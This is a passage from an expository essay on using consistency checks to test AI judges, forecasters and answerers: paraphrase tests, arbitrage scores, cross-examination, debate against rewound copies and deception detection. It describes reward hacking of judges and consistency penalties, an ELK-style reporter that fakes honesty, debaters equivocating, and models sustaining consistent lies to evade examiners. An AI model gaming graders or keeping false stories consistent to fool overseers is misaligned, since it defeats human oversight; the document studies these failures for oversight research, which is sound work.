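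The examiner could also run the test in reverse by attaching the preamble to explanations that lack it. If explanations that failed before now pass, the judge is rewarding the preamble. She does not need to know which explanations are right, only that the preamble adds nothing to them. But she has to suspect the preamble first, whereas a general paraphrase might catch an exploit that nobody had thought of.

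In another case from the same report, the model and the human reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement, but gave different reasons. The judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. If an honest explanation happens to contain the right phrase, a judge like this will also fail it once someone rewords it. A single flip from pass to fail therefore shows that the judge depends on vocabulary, but not that anyone took advantage of it. If the share of passing explanations that fail after rewording is much larger after optimisation than before, the optimiser has probably been selecting for wording.

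### Stable judges that are still wrong

Wahi describes a separate failure that rewording could not have caught. A judge rated software directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi tuned its instructions on 15 directories until it matched the human score on 12 of them, or 80% (unrelated to the 80% pass rate above). With the same instructions, the judge matched the human score on only 28 of the full set of 54 directories, or 51.9%. If the same 12 still matched, the judge agreed on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

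Part of that gap may come from the labels. Senior engineers scored only the 15 tuning directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Whatever caused the gap, the judge's ratings could have stayed the same when variables were renamed and still have differed from the engineers' scores. Detecting that disagreement requires labels from outside the tuning set.

An earlier accident in the same project produced an almost perfectly stable judge. The optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any scores, and the software silently recorded a 3 for every quality of every directory. Such constant scores pass every rewording test. They also reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, because the human scores tended to be nearer 3 than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the system adopted the broken instructions.

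The remedy is to add tests in which the score should change. Dev and colleagues include a test that rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the grading rules, which should change the judge's verdict. Wahi's examples suggest another. The judge gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness even though its code never released the memory it used, while the human expert gave it 1. An examiner could add the same fault to sound code and check that the robustness score falls.

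### When rewording changes the meaning

The main objection to these tests is that a paraphrase may not mean the same as the original. If a paraphrase changes "the drug may reduce deaths" to "the drug reduces deaths", a good judge should change its score, but the test would wrongly count that change as a fault. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledged that some might still describe a different event.

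Such false alarms can be frequent. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 automated tests of three language models on ordinary language tasks, using 36 kinds of change. On average, 18% of the tests reported a failure. The researchers checked 937 of these reported failures by hand and found that about 62% were real and the rest were false alarms. If that share held across all the tests, the true failure rate would be about 11%. Some false alarms came from changes that had altered the meaning, and others from pairs of outputs that differed but were both acceptable.

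The quality of the paraphraser probably contributed. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which covers the same set of 36 changes, used the open model Hermes 2 for the more complex rewordings and noted that GPT-4 might have done better. Current models should make fewer such mistakes. A paraphraser can also correct a mistake in the text it rewrites. The score would then change for a good reason, and the examiner would wrongly blame the wording.

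Even with a perfect paraphraser, the right test depends on what the grader is meant to measure. Formatting should not affect a score for factual accuracy, but it may affect one for professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision and can raise one for coverage. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) therefore used a language model to design tests from each judge's specification. One test for a toxicity judge adds a belittling sentence without swear words to a neutral text and checks that the toxicity score does not fall by more than the noise allowance.

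Ludwick and Hsiao then put every test through three checks. The planned change and its expected effect must fit the judge's purpose, the new text must actually make that change, and the expected effect must hold for that text. If 90% of the cases that reach each check pass it, only 73% pass all three. They keep a planned change only if most of its sampled cases pass.

Across five kinds of judge, this produced 3.7 times as many valid groups of tests as Dev and colleagues' fixed set, and it found faults in judges of professionalism and toxicity where the fixed set found none. For judges of factual faithfulness, the test results also ranked 11 models in nearly the same order as human labels did (rank correlation 0.85, against 0.10 for the fixed set). This is good evidence that well-chosen tests measure something real, though only for one kind of judge. Language models perform the three checks,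 so a change in meaning that they miss will still cause a false alarm.

Formal logic offers a stricter guarantee because its equivalences hold whatever the sentences are about. For example, "if it rained, the match was cancelled" is equivalent to "if the match was not cancelled, it did not rain". *LGMT* (2026) derived 20 types of change from rules like this and applied them to problems about what follows from a set of statements. An audit of its reported failures suggested that few were false alarms. The method suits arguments that translate cleanly into logic, which excludes most research proposals and nearly all judgments of style.

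For everything else, a person can compare the two versions, and how much work that takes depends on the material. Dev and colleagues' reviewers accepted the reworded essays and short answers without edits. When the tool altered long records of an AI agent's actions so that they broke a rule, the reviewers had to correct 14 of 16.

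## Forecasts that contradict each other

A paraphrase test compares two answers to the same question. Answers to different questions can also contradict each other, because the probability of one event limits the probabilities of others. Forecasts suit this kind of check well because each has a correct outcome, but nobody can use it as an answer key until the forecast date, which may be years away.

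Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automated test of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked a model logically related questions separately, so that it could not adjust one answer to fit another, and then checked whether its probabilities were consistent.

### Ten rules

The test uses ten rules of probability. In plain words, with A, B and C standing for events:

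- **Negation:** the chance that A happens and the chance that it doesn't add up to 100%.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same question get the same probability.
- **Consequence:** if A cannot happen without B, A is no likelier than B.
- **And:** the chance that A and B both happen is no higher than the chance of either one, and no lower than the sum of their chances minus 100%.
- **Or:** the chance that at least one of them happens is no lower than the chance of either one, and no higher than the sum of their chances.
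- **And-or:** the chances of A and of B add up to the same total as the chances of "both" and of "at least one".
- **But:** the chance of at least one equals the chance of A plus the chance of B without A.
- **Conditional:** the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both.
- **Chained conditional:** the same holds for three events in a row.
- **Expected evidence:** the chance of A equals the average of its chance if B happens and its chance if B doesn't, weighted by how likely B is.

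If $F(A)$ is the probability that the forecaster gives to A, the formulas for negation, consequence and the conditional rule are

$$F(A) + F(\text{not } A) = 1,$$

$$F(A) \le F(B) \quad \text{whenever A implies B},$$

$$F(A) \times F(B \mid A) = F(A \text{ and } B).$$

Suppose a model gives a politician a 40% chance of nomination and a 50% chance of winning the election if nominated. To be consistent, it must give a 20% chance to the politician being nominated and winning. If it gives 30%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

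Fluri and colleagues had tried simpler versions in 2023 on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked, for example, what the men's 100-metre world record would be in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Nobody knows the answers, but the record time can't go up. On 50 questions about quantities that can move in only one direction, GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts broke the pattern badly 42% of the time and GPT-4's 16%. The bail reversals described earlier occurred in only 78 of 1,560 cases (5%). Fluri and colleagues suspected that the rate was low because each case had only a few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule consistently.

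### Putting a price on a contradiction

A gap of ten percentage points can be minor or serious. Suppose a forecaster gives one event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, and gives another event 89% and its opposite 1%. Each pair adds up to ten points more or less than 100%. But in the second pair, the 89% forecast implies an 11% chance for the opposite, eleven times what the forecaster gave it.

Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the probabilities as market prices and measure the profit that a trader could guarantee. If a ticket pays $1 when an event happens, a forecaster who gives 60% to both sides of a yes-or-no question values the ticket for each side at 60 cents. A trader can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20 and will have to pay out only $1, because exactly one ticket wins. Making a riskless profit from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage.

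If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat the deal forever and every contradiction would be worth an infinite amount. So the researchers assume a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\log p' - \log p$ dollars if the event happens and $\log(1-p') - \log(1-p)$ if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. The size of a contradiction is the largest profit the trader can be sure of. For negation, this works out as

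$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{F(A)\,(1-F(\text{not }A))} + \sqrt{(1-F(A))\,F(\text{not }A)}\right).$$

When the two probabilities add up to 1, the expression in the large brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the expression is $\sqrt{0.20} + \sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.995$, and the profit is about 0.01. For 0.6 and 0.6, the expression is $2\sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.980$, and the profit is about 0.04.

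When both prices are 0.6, the trader moves them down to 0.5. She loses about 0.18 on whichever side turns out to be true and gains about 0.22 on the other, so she is 0.04 ahead either way. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 would earn her about 0.057, more than five times as much as 0.5 and 0.6.

Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. They also used a statistical measure to test whether a contradiction was too large to be noise from a forecaster that estimated each probability from 400 simulated futures.

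### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Comparing consistency with accuracy required questions with known outcomes. Of these, 242 came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 were generated from news articles. All of them were about events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the related questions, and a language model then rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation.

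The eight language models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, all since superseded. They made fifteen forecasters, because the researchers used two versions of GPT-4o and had some models answer both directly and after written reasoning. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of related questions. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They left out forecasters that scored above 0.25.

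Contradictions were common. On questions from the forecasting sites, o1-mini failed the negation rule 58% of the time and the conditional rule 41% of the time. The table shows the correlation between the size of forecasters' contradictions and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The last column, worked out from the rules, shows whether a forecaster would pass by answering 50% to every question.

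| Rule | Forecasting sites | News questions | Does 50% always pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
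| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The 0.92 is the best of many correlations, each based on at most fifteen forecasters, so it probably overstates how well the method works. The conditional rule did correlate well on both sets of questions, though, including with the statistical measure (0.87 and 0.69). The correlation for negation, the most obvious rule, had the wrong sign on the news questions.

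The last column suggests why some rules are so uninformative. A forecaster that always answers 50% uses no knowledge of the questions, yet it passes seven of the ten rules. The three it breaks had the three highest correlations on the news questions. Rules that vague answers cannot satisfy may be better tests of knowledge, although the "and" rule, which they can satisfy, also did fairly well.

Models that do better on one task tend to do better on others. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations were only modestly higher for the combined arbitrage score, but reached 0.85 and 0.66 for the combined statistical score.

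There is newer evidence in the same direction. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on forecasts of stock returns in late 2025. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Instead of testing chosen rules one at a time, they computed the best Dutch book against all of a model's answers together:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_{j} \; \sum_{i} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

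Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, $b_i$ is the amount bet on it (negative for a bet against), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The trader picks the bets that make her worst outcome as good as possible.

In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall slightly, by up to one standard deviation, and a 38.33% chance that it would be slightly positive. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave an 81.67% chance that the return would land in either range. A trader who bets a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third against the combined one is guaranteed a profit of 0.011 units. Raising the two narrow probabilities and lowering the combined one by that same amount, 1.1 percentage points each, would make the forecasts consistent.

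Average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, as one might expect when daily stock returns are so hard to predict. The rankings by profit and by Brier score largely agreed (rank correlation 0.91), but consistency distinguished more pairs of models than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs, 101 differed clearly in guaranteed profit and only 32 in Brier score.

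Some of that agreement follows from arithmetic. If a forecaster gives 60% to both sides of a question, its squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36 whichever side wins, an average of 0.26. Changing both answers to 50% would lower the average to 0.25 without any new knowledge. For every contradictory set of forecasts, some consistent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens. Contradictions are therefore a cause of inaccuracy as well as a symptom of it. Some of the models were also trained on data from after the test period, which may have inflated the correlation, because a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both consistent and accurate.

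Consistency also depended on the prompt. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding details irrelevant to the return could multiply the guaranteed profit by about ten. A relevant news headline also made the forecasts less consistent, as did instructions to start from how often past returns had fallen in each range. An examiner comparing two models therefore has to use the same prompts for both, and should probably try several.

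These correlations help an examiner choose between forecasters, but she can't use them to identify which of a forecaster's answers are wrong or to estimate what share of its wrong answers the checks would catch. Neither team trained its forecasters to score well on consistency or planted misleading forecasts among the honest ones, so the results also can't show whether the checks would expose a model that was gaming its grader.

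Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028 and built 3,000 consistency tests from them. GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation tests and 66% of the conditional ones. Until the outcomes are known, nobody can check whether consistency tracks accuracy as well over several years as it does over a few months.

### Repairing a forecaster by arbitrage

The trader's calculation also produces corrected prices that no longer contradict each other. If a forecaster gives 70% to a question and 40% to a paraphrase of it, the corrected price for both is 55.5%. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster, a program that wraps around an ordinary forecaster. Given a question, it generates the related questions, gets the ordinary forecaster's probability for each, calculates the corrected prices and returns the one for the original question.

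One pass doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program combines 50 and 60 to give about 55% for the first, and 60 and 70 to give about 65% for the second, so the gap is still about ten points. Repeating the procedure on its own output narrows the gap but quickly becomes expensive. Applying all ten rules once takes 49 calls to a language model per question. Applying them four layers deep would take nearly six million calls and cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini. The researchers therefore tried only a few rules.

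The next table gives the results on the news questions after four rounds of repair. The middle columns show how often the forecaster failed each rule.

| Repaired with | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence | Conditional | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 27% | 27% | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 25% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 28% | 95% | 0.175 |
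| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 21% | 98% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 20% | 87% | 0.173 |

Each repair improved consistency on the rule it used, but the results on the other rules were erratic. Repairing negation more than doubled the average violation of the conditional rule, which had been the best guide to accuracy, and raised failures of the "and" rule from 20% to 65%. The expected-evidence repair was the most encouraging, cutting the average violation across all ten rules from 0.030 to 0.017. Accuracy improved slightly in two versions and got worse in the other two. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably improve either accuracy or consistency on rules it had not used.

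This looks odd, because removing a contradiction always lowers the total error. The likely explanation is that the guarantee covers all the related questions together, while the Brier score here counted only the original one. For example, a forecaster might give 80% to an event that does happen and 50% to its not happening. The repair changes these to 67% and 33%, which lowers the total squared error from 0.29 to 0.22 but makes the answer to the original question worse. If a model handles negated questions less well than plain ones, a negation repair will keep moving good answers towards bad ones.

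Fluri and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem when they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. Serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the model did no better on paraphrases or on Bayes' rule, which is closely related to the conditional rule.

### Training against the trader

Training might do better than patching, because it changes the model that produces all the answers. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small language models by penalizing them for the trader's guaranteed profit. The profit from negation fell about a hundredfold, and in every run the improvement carried over to a more complex logical pattern not used in training. These results are more encouraging than those of the repair experiment, although the models were much smaller than commercial ones.

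But half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers, which satisfied the penalty without making the models more accurate. This is reward hacking, with the consistency check as the grader. Dragonevskiy prevented the collapse by adding a term for calibration, meaning that statements given a 70% probability should turn out true about 70% of the time. Testing calibration requires some statements whose truth is known, so this fix needed a small answer key.

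In the largest model, with seven billion parameters, contradictions nearly disappeared after training, but the model was also almost completely certain about most items. Its low inconsistency may just reflect overconfidence, because a forecaster that is certain of one complete story never contradicts itself. Made-up facts were no rarer after training, and Dragonevskiy describes coherence as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

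The same work gives one reason why better text prediction alone won't remove the contradictions. Suppose half of the authors in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A perfect text predictor might give the claim 70% when the question is in one style and 30% when it is in the other. Each number is a correct prediction of how often authors who write in that style assert the claim, but the two can't both be the probability that the claim is true.

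### One coherent but false picture

A forecaster can pass every consistency test and still be wrong, however well the rules are chosen. Suppose a forecaster is wrongly convinced that a country is about to cancel next year's election. It gives the election a 5% chance of taking place and a 95% chance of not taking place. It gives the opposition a 40% chance of winning if there is a vote, and a 2% chance of winning an election next year. These forecasts are consistent, since 5% and 95% add up to 100%, 2% is less than 5%, and 5% of 40% is 2%. But if the election is in fact almost certain to go ahead, the opposition's chance of winning should be close to 40%, and the 2% forecast is too low by a factor of about twenty.

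This forecaster would pass any further test of the same kind. As Andrews and Sarkar explain, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader has no guaranteed profit exactly when some probability distribution, correct or not, fits all the answers. Their example is a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A trader could make a fortune from that forecaster, but she would need knowledge of the world to do it.

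One reply is that more questions make a false set of forecasts harder to maintain, which is partly true when the questions concern facts that people can check. The examiner could ask whether the electoral commission will register candidates next month and whether printers will receive the order for ballot papers. If the forecaster answers no, events will soon prove it wrong. If it answers yes, its confidence that the election won't happen looks strange, although it can still avoid a strict contradiction by predicting a late cancellation. The extra questions help here because they give the examiner a partial answer key.

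When questions never lead to a checkable fact, how much consistency checks help depends on why the forecasts are false. A sincere but mistaken forecaster needs no extra effort to be consistent, because it answers every question from what it believes. A model that hides an accurate view behind an invented one must keep the invented view consistent across all its answers, which gets harder with more questions.

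### Whether a false story can be made too costly

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine how far that burden could protect an examiner. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. Another, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is really happening.

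People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. The training may produce an honest reporter, which translates the predictor's knowledge into plain answers, or an imitator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people can see what happened. But if a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so well that nobody could notice, the imitator will report that the diamond is safe.

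Each of the imitator's answers may look reasonable on its own, so Christiano and colleagues proposed comparing answers across many situations and penalising suspicious patterns. In their example, a robber will take the diamond unless the system prevents it. An average plan has a 1% chance of protecting the diamond and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond merely looks safe. Some plans repeatedly access one location in memory, which helps corrupt the camera. The predictor correctly assigns these plans a 49% chance of tampering, so under them the diamond looks safe about half the time. The people can see the memory accesses but don't understand what they do.

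Whenever the diamond looks safe, the imitator reasons as a person would and treats protection and tampering as equally good explanations. Over many such plans, it reports tampering in 25% of cases and real protection in 25%, but both together in only 0.5%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The honest reporter reports tampering in 49% of cases, protection in 1% and both in 0.5%, as expected for unrelated events. An examiner can penalise the imitator for reporting both together so rarely, without knowing why the memory accesses matter.

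A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers until the pattern disappears. It would have to consider how each answer fits with its answers about other situations, without knowing which situations the examiner will pick, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Telling the truth might then be the way to pass that requires the least computation, and training that penalises computation would favour it.

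Christiano and colleagues doubted that consistency checks would always work. They suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. Cheating might also take little computation. A cheating reporter has to satisfy only the checks that people can apply, so the computation it needs depends largely on how complicated people's picture of the world is. The computation needed for honest translation can grow with the complexity of the predictor's picture, which may be far greater. A cheating reporter might get by with a rough model only twice the size of the human one, even if the predictor's were a trillion times larger. They called this argument "very far from watertight" and left open the possibility that some check makes honest reporting take much less computation than cheating.

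The examiner also judges consistency by her own beliefs, some of which are wrong, and adding more checks would not fix this. An honest reporter will sometimes contradict her beliefs, so a dishonest one that tailors its answers to them may get a better consistency score. Penalizing inconsistency more heavily in training would then only increase the dishonest reporter's advantage.

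## One model questions another

The checks on forecasts apply fixed rules, so the examiner can choose all the related questions before seeing any answers. In cross-examination, each question can depend on the answers so far. The questioner takes one claim, asks questions that bear on it, and looks for an answer that contradicts it. If a witness says he read a letter on Tuesday and later says it arrived on Thursday, at least one of those statements is false.

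Lawyers use this method against witnesses. *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination* (De Benedetto and Peruzzi, 2026) argues that the method's main goal is to undermine testimony. As with any consistency check, the contradiction about the letter doesn't show which statement is false, but it gives a court reason to stop relying on the witness.

### Seven questions about a piece of trivia

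Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, automated the method with GPT-3, the original ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B, all now outdated. One model, the answerer, stated its answer to a factual question as a claim. Another, the questioner, read the claim and wrote questions about it. After reading the answers, the questioner could ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds, and then had to declare the claim correct or incorrect. The researchers counted any other verdict as a rejection. In most of the tests, the same model played both parts under different instructions.

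In one example, the answerer claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. The questioner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the answerer replied "Hymenaeus", and the questioner rejected the claim.

Cohen and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four collections. They marked the verdicts against the correct answers, which the questioner never saw. The table gives the results when ChatGPT questioned itself three times about each claim and the majority verdict counted. For comparison, the last column shows how many wrong claims ChatGPT withdrew when the researchers simply asked whether it was sure.

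| Collection | Wrong claims rejected | Share of rejected claims that were wrong | Wrong claims withdrawn after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 75.8% | 86.6% | 25.2% |
| TriviaQA | 80.8% | 84.5% | 17.9% |
| Natural Questions | 76.1% | 82.3% | 29.1% |
| PopQA | 84.0% | 87.0% | 35.7% |

The questioner therefore accepted between 16% and 24% of the wrong claims. It also rejected some correct ones. On PopQA, where 45.6% of ChatGPT's claims were correct, the figures imply that it rejected about 15% of those.

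The questioner asked six to seven questions per claim on average, including follow-ups. It is unclear how much the follow-ups helped. When GPT-3 questioned itself without them, the share of wrong claims it caught was about six or seven percentage points lower than in the version with three votes, but about the same as in a single full examination.

### Wrong answers that agree with each other

If six questions each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a false claim, only 1.6% of false claims would survive all six. The survival rate in *LM vs LM* was much higher, partly because a model's answers about related facts are not independent.

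Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of those where the questioner had accepted a false claim, the answerer had got at least one question wrong. The researchers suspected that the model held many false beliefs that agreed with each other, a small-scale version of the coherent but false forecasts described earlier. Wrong replies also contributed to mistaken rejections, appearing in 45% of the examinations where the questioner had rejected a correct claim. These percentages are rough because the sample was small.

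One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Under questioning it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner, which is true of a cube. Asking for the number of edges would not have exposed the mistake, because both shapes have 12, but asking for the number of faces might have. Corners minus edges plus faces must equal 2 for any convex polyhedron, and if the model had correctly said that an octahedron has eight faces, its numbers would have given 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. But a model that had completely confused the two shapes would have said six faces, and its numbers would have satisfied the formula.

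*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for a person who questions a single model. She accepts an answer only because of the checks it has passed, however persuasive the rest of the conversation was. For each kind of check, she needs a limit on how often it passes a false claim and another on how often she will carry it out wrongly. The first limit is hard to estimate because a check that usually works may fail whenever the model has a matching false belief.

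Asking the same question repeatedly is an even weaker test. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

Questions about neighbouring facts better predicted which answers the model would keep when contradicted. If the original question asked who held a post in a mathematical society, the neighbouring questions might ask about that person's career. Xu and colleagues wrote about eight such questions per fact and ranked the facts by how often the model answered them correctly. When other agents contradicted the model, its accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the top 35% of facts and by 28.8 on the bottom 35%. This test measures how easily a model gives up a right answer, not whether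 it lies. The ranking also requires correct answers to the neighbouring questions, so an examiner can use it on a hard question only if she can check the easier facts around it.

### Questioning an earlier copy

An answerer can also avoid a contradiction by changing what its words meant. Researchers ran into this problem in 2019 while testing debates in which people argued about physics puzzles. One side defended an answer, the other attacked it and a judge decided. The dishonest side often used a phrase in one sense to defend one step of an argument and in another sense to defend the next.

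Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If its opponent challenges one of these counts, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5 for the lower range or 5 and 7 for the upper range. Either list looks fine to a judge who sees only that part of the argument.

To address this, the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater from before the challenge. The opponent asks the copy whether "between" includes the end points. If the copy answers yes, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it answers no, the upper range contains only 7. The copy cannot pick the more convenient meaning, because it has not seen which range the opponent will challenge. The opponent can also ask several copies that cannot communicate with each other, and show the judge any disagreement.

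This forces a debater to settle the details of its argument in advance. In an idealised mathematical version, where debaters have unlimited ability and the judge is a simple program, ordinary debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Questioning earlier copies extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. The opponent can ask copies about any small piece of such a solution, so a debater that makes up the pieces as it goes along will eventually contradict itself.

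Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers replayed debates from an earlier point, or proposed sending a teammate out of the room to answer later. Their informal trials did not produce a detection rate. AI models are easy to copy. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) starts from the observation that whoever runs a model can return it to an earlier state and continue from there, and the model won't remember the other runs.

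A copy still has all the information the debater had when the copy was made. If the debater had already prepared a consistent false argument, or could predict the challenge, the copy will give matching answers. The copy may also refuse to commit to an answer, but if the debater later relies on the disputed point, the opponent can show the judge that refusal. An opponent could also ask something so obscure that two honest copies would answer differently, so a disagreement should count against a debater only if the question matters to the argument.

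### A hard question and an easier one

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for deception by pairing a hard question with an easier one that depends on the same fact. They gave models a shuffled list of statements such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres", along with the rule that contacts can be chained, so anyone who can contact Lucy can also contact Brenda. Some lists formed a complete chain from one person to another, and others were missing one link.

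Suppose a chain of 40 people is missing the link between the 20th and 21st, and there is no other route. An examiner might ask a model the hard question of whether the 1st person can contact the 40th, then, in the same conversation, the easier question of whether the 16th can contact the 25th. Both answers should be no. If the model answers yes to the hard question and no to the easier one, it has contradicted itself, and the examiner can detect this without tracing the chain.

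Wu and colleagues tested 16 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, on chains of 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 questions for each type and length. They treated the answer to the easier question as the model's belief, so a wrong answer to the hard one looked like a false statement made knowingly. They acknowledged that a model might also fail the hard question because it could not solve it. To rule out random guessing, they added a measure of bias:

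$$\rho = \log\frac{\text{share of complete chains answered correctly}}{\text{share of broken chains answered correctly}}.$$

A model that guesses at random scores about 0. A model that answers correctly for 90% of complete chains and 45% of broken ones scores log 2, or about 0.69, because it tends to report connections that don't exist. The researchers also asked every question in reverse ("cannot contact") to cancel out any general tendency to say yes. They took high scores on both contradiction and bias as strong evidence of deception.

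Both scores rose as the chains got longer. Stronger models began to contradict themselves when chains reached about 20 people, while phi-4, a small Microsoft model, did so at 5. Models with more contradictions also tended to be more biased (rank correlation above 0.69).

The results show that the models were inconsistent, but they are weak evidence of deception. A model might be able to trace a short chain but not a long one, and might treat any long list of contacts as complete. It would get nearly every long broken chain wrong and nearly every complete one right, which would give it a high bias score. It would then answer the easier question correctly, which would give it a high contradiction score. Reversing the wording doesn't rule out this explanation, because the model's mistake concerns the chain and not the word "yes".

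Another of the team's experiments suggests the same thing. They told GPT-4o and Gemma 2 that the user had a strong intuition that a connection existed, which gave the models a reason to agree falsely. The models became more biased towards reporting connections, but the contradiction score hardly changed. If that score mainly measured lying, a reason to lie should have raised it more. Whatever the cause, an examiner can still use such pairs to find unreliable answers to hard questions.

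### Interrogating an invented person

Researchers and companies sometimes use role-playing AI agents in place of human participants, for example as simulated patients or survey respondents. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agents' invented identities would stay consistent under long interrogation. They questioned ten agents from each of eight systems and put 63 real people through the same procedure.

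Each session began with ten basic questions on topics such as birth year, work and family. A language model then asked 40 more, each building on earlier answers, and looked up the places and institutions that the participant mentioned. At the end it repeated the basic questions. Another language model read the whole record and marked contradictions. Some contradictions appeared only when it combined several answers, no two of which conflicted. For example, one agent named its spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and later still gave 2018 as the date on its marriage certificate.

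Real people contradicted an earlier answer in about 6% of turns, while agents from five of the eight systems did so in only 2% to 4%. An examiner who counted only contradictions would therefore have found most of the invented people more believable than the real ones.

The agents fell short mainly by not answering. People gave a substantive reply in 86% of turns, compared with between 11% and 81% for the eight systems. Agents from one system, Twin-2K-500, contradicted themselves in only 2% of turns but gave a substantive reply in just 38%. Kim and colleagues therefore combined the two rates with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low:

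$$\frac{2 \times 0.98 \times 0.38}{0.98 + 0.38} \approx 0.55.$$

An ordinary average would give 0.68. On this combined measure, people averaged 0.90 and agents from the best system 0.81.

Repeating the basic questions exposed cruder failures. One agent gave its birth year as 1999 and then as 1944, although its earlier answer was still in the conversation. The marking was imperfect, because the language model counted an annoyed human's reply, "I already answered that," as an inconsistency.

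These agents invented facts because their instructions told them to play a part. The study therefore tests how well a made-up story holds together. That is closer to deception than a trivia mistake is, but the agents could not get a better grade by fooling anyone.

### Answerers that mean to deceive

Cohen and colleagues told models to produce wrong answers on purpose, and ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of its own after three examinations. But the model being questioned had not been told to defend the false claim, so it could answer truthfully. The test shows that the questioner can recognise a false claim when the replies are honest.

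A deceiver that expects questions is a harder case. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) found that some models told to deceive often kept their story consistent under follow-up questions, while others mostly dropped it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that an examiner can often find out what a model believes by asking in several different wordings and checking that the answers agree. If the model is keeping up a lie, however, those answers may be part of the lie. The examiner then has to infer the model's beliefs from what it says or does elsewhere.

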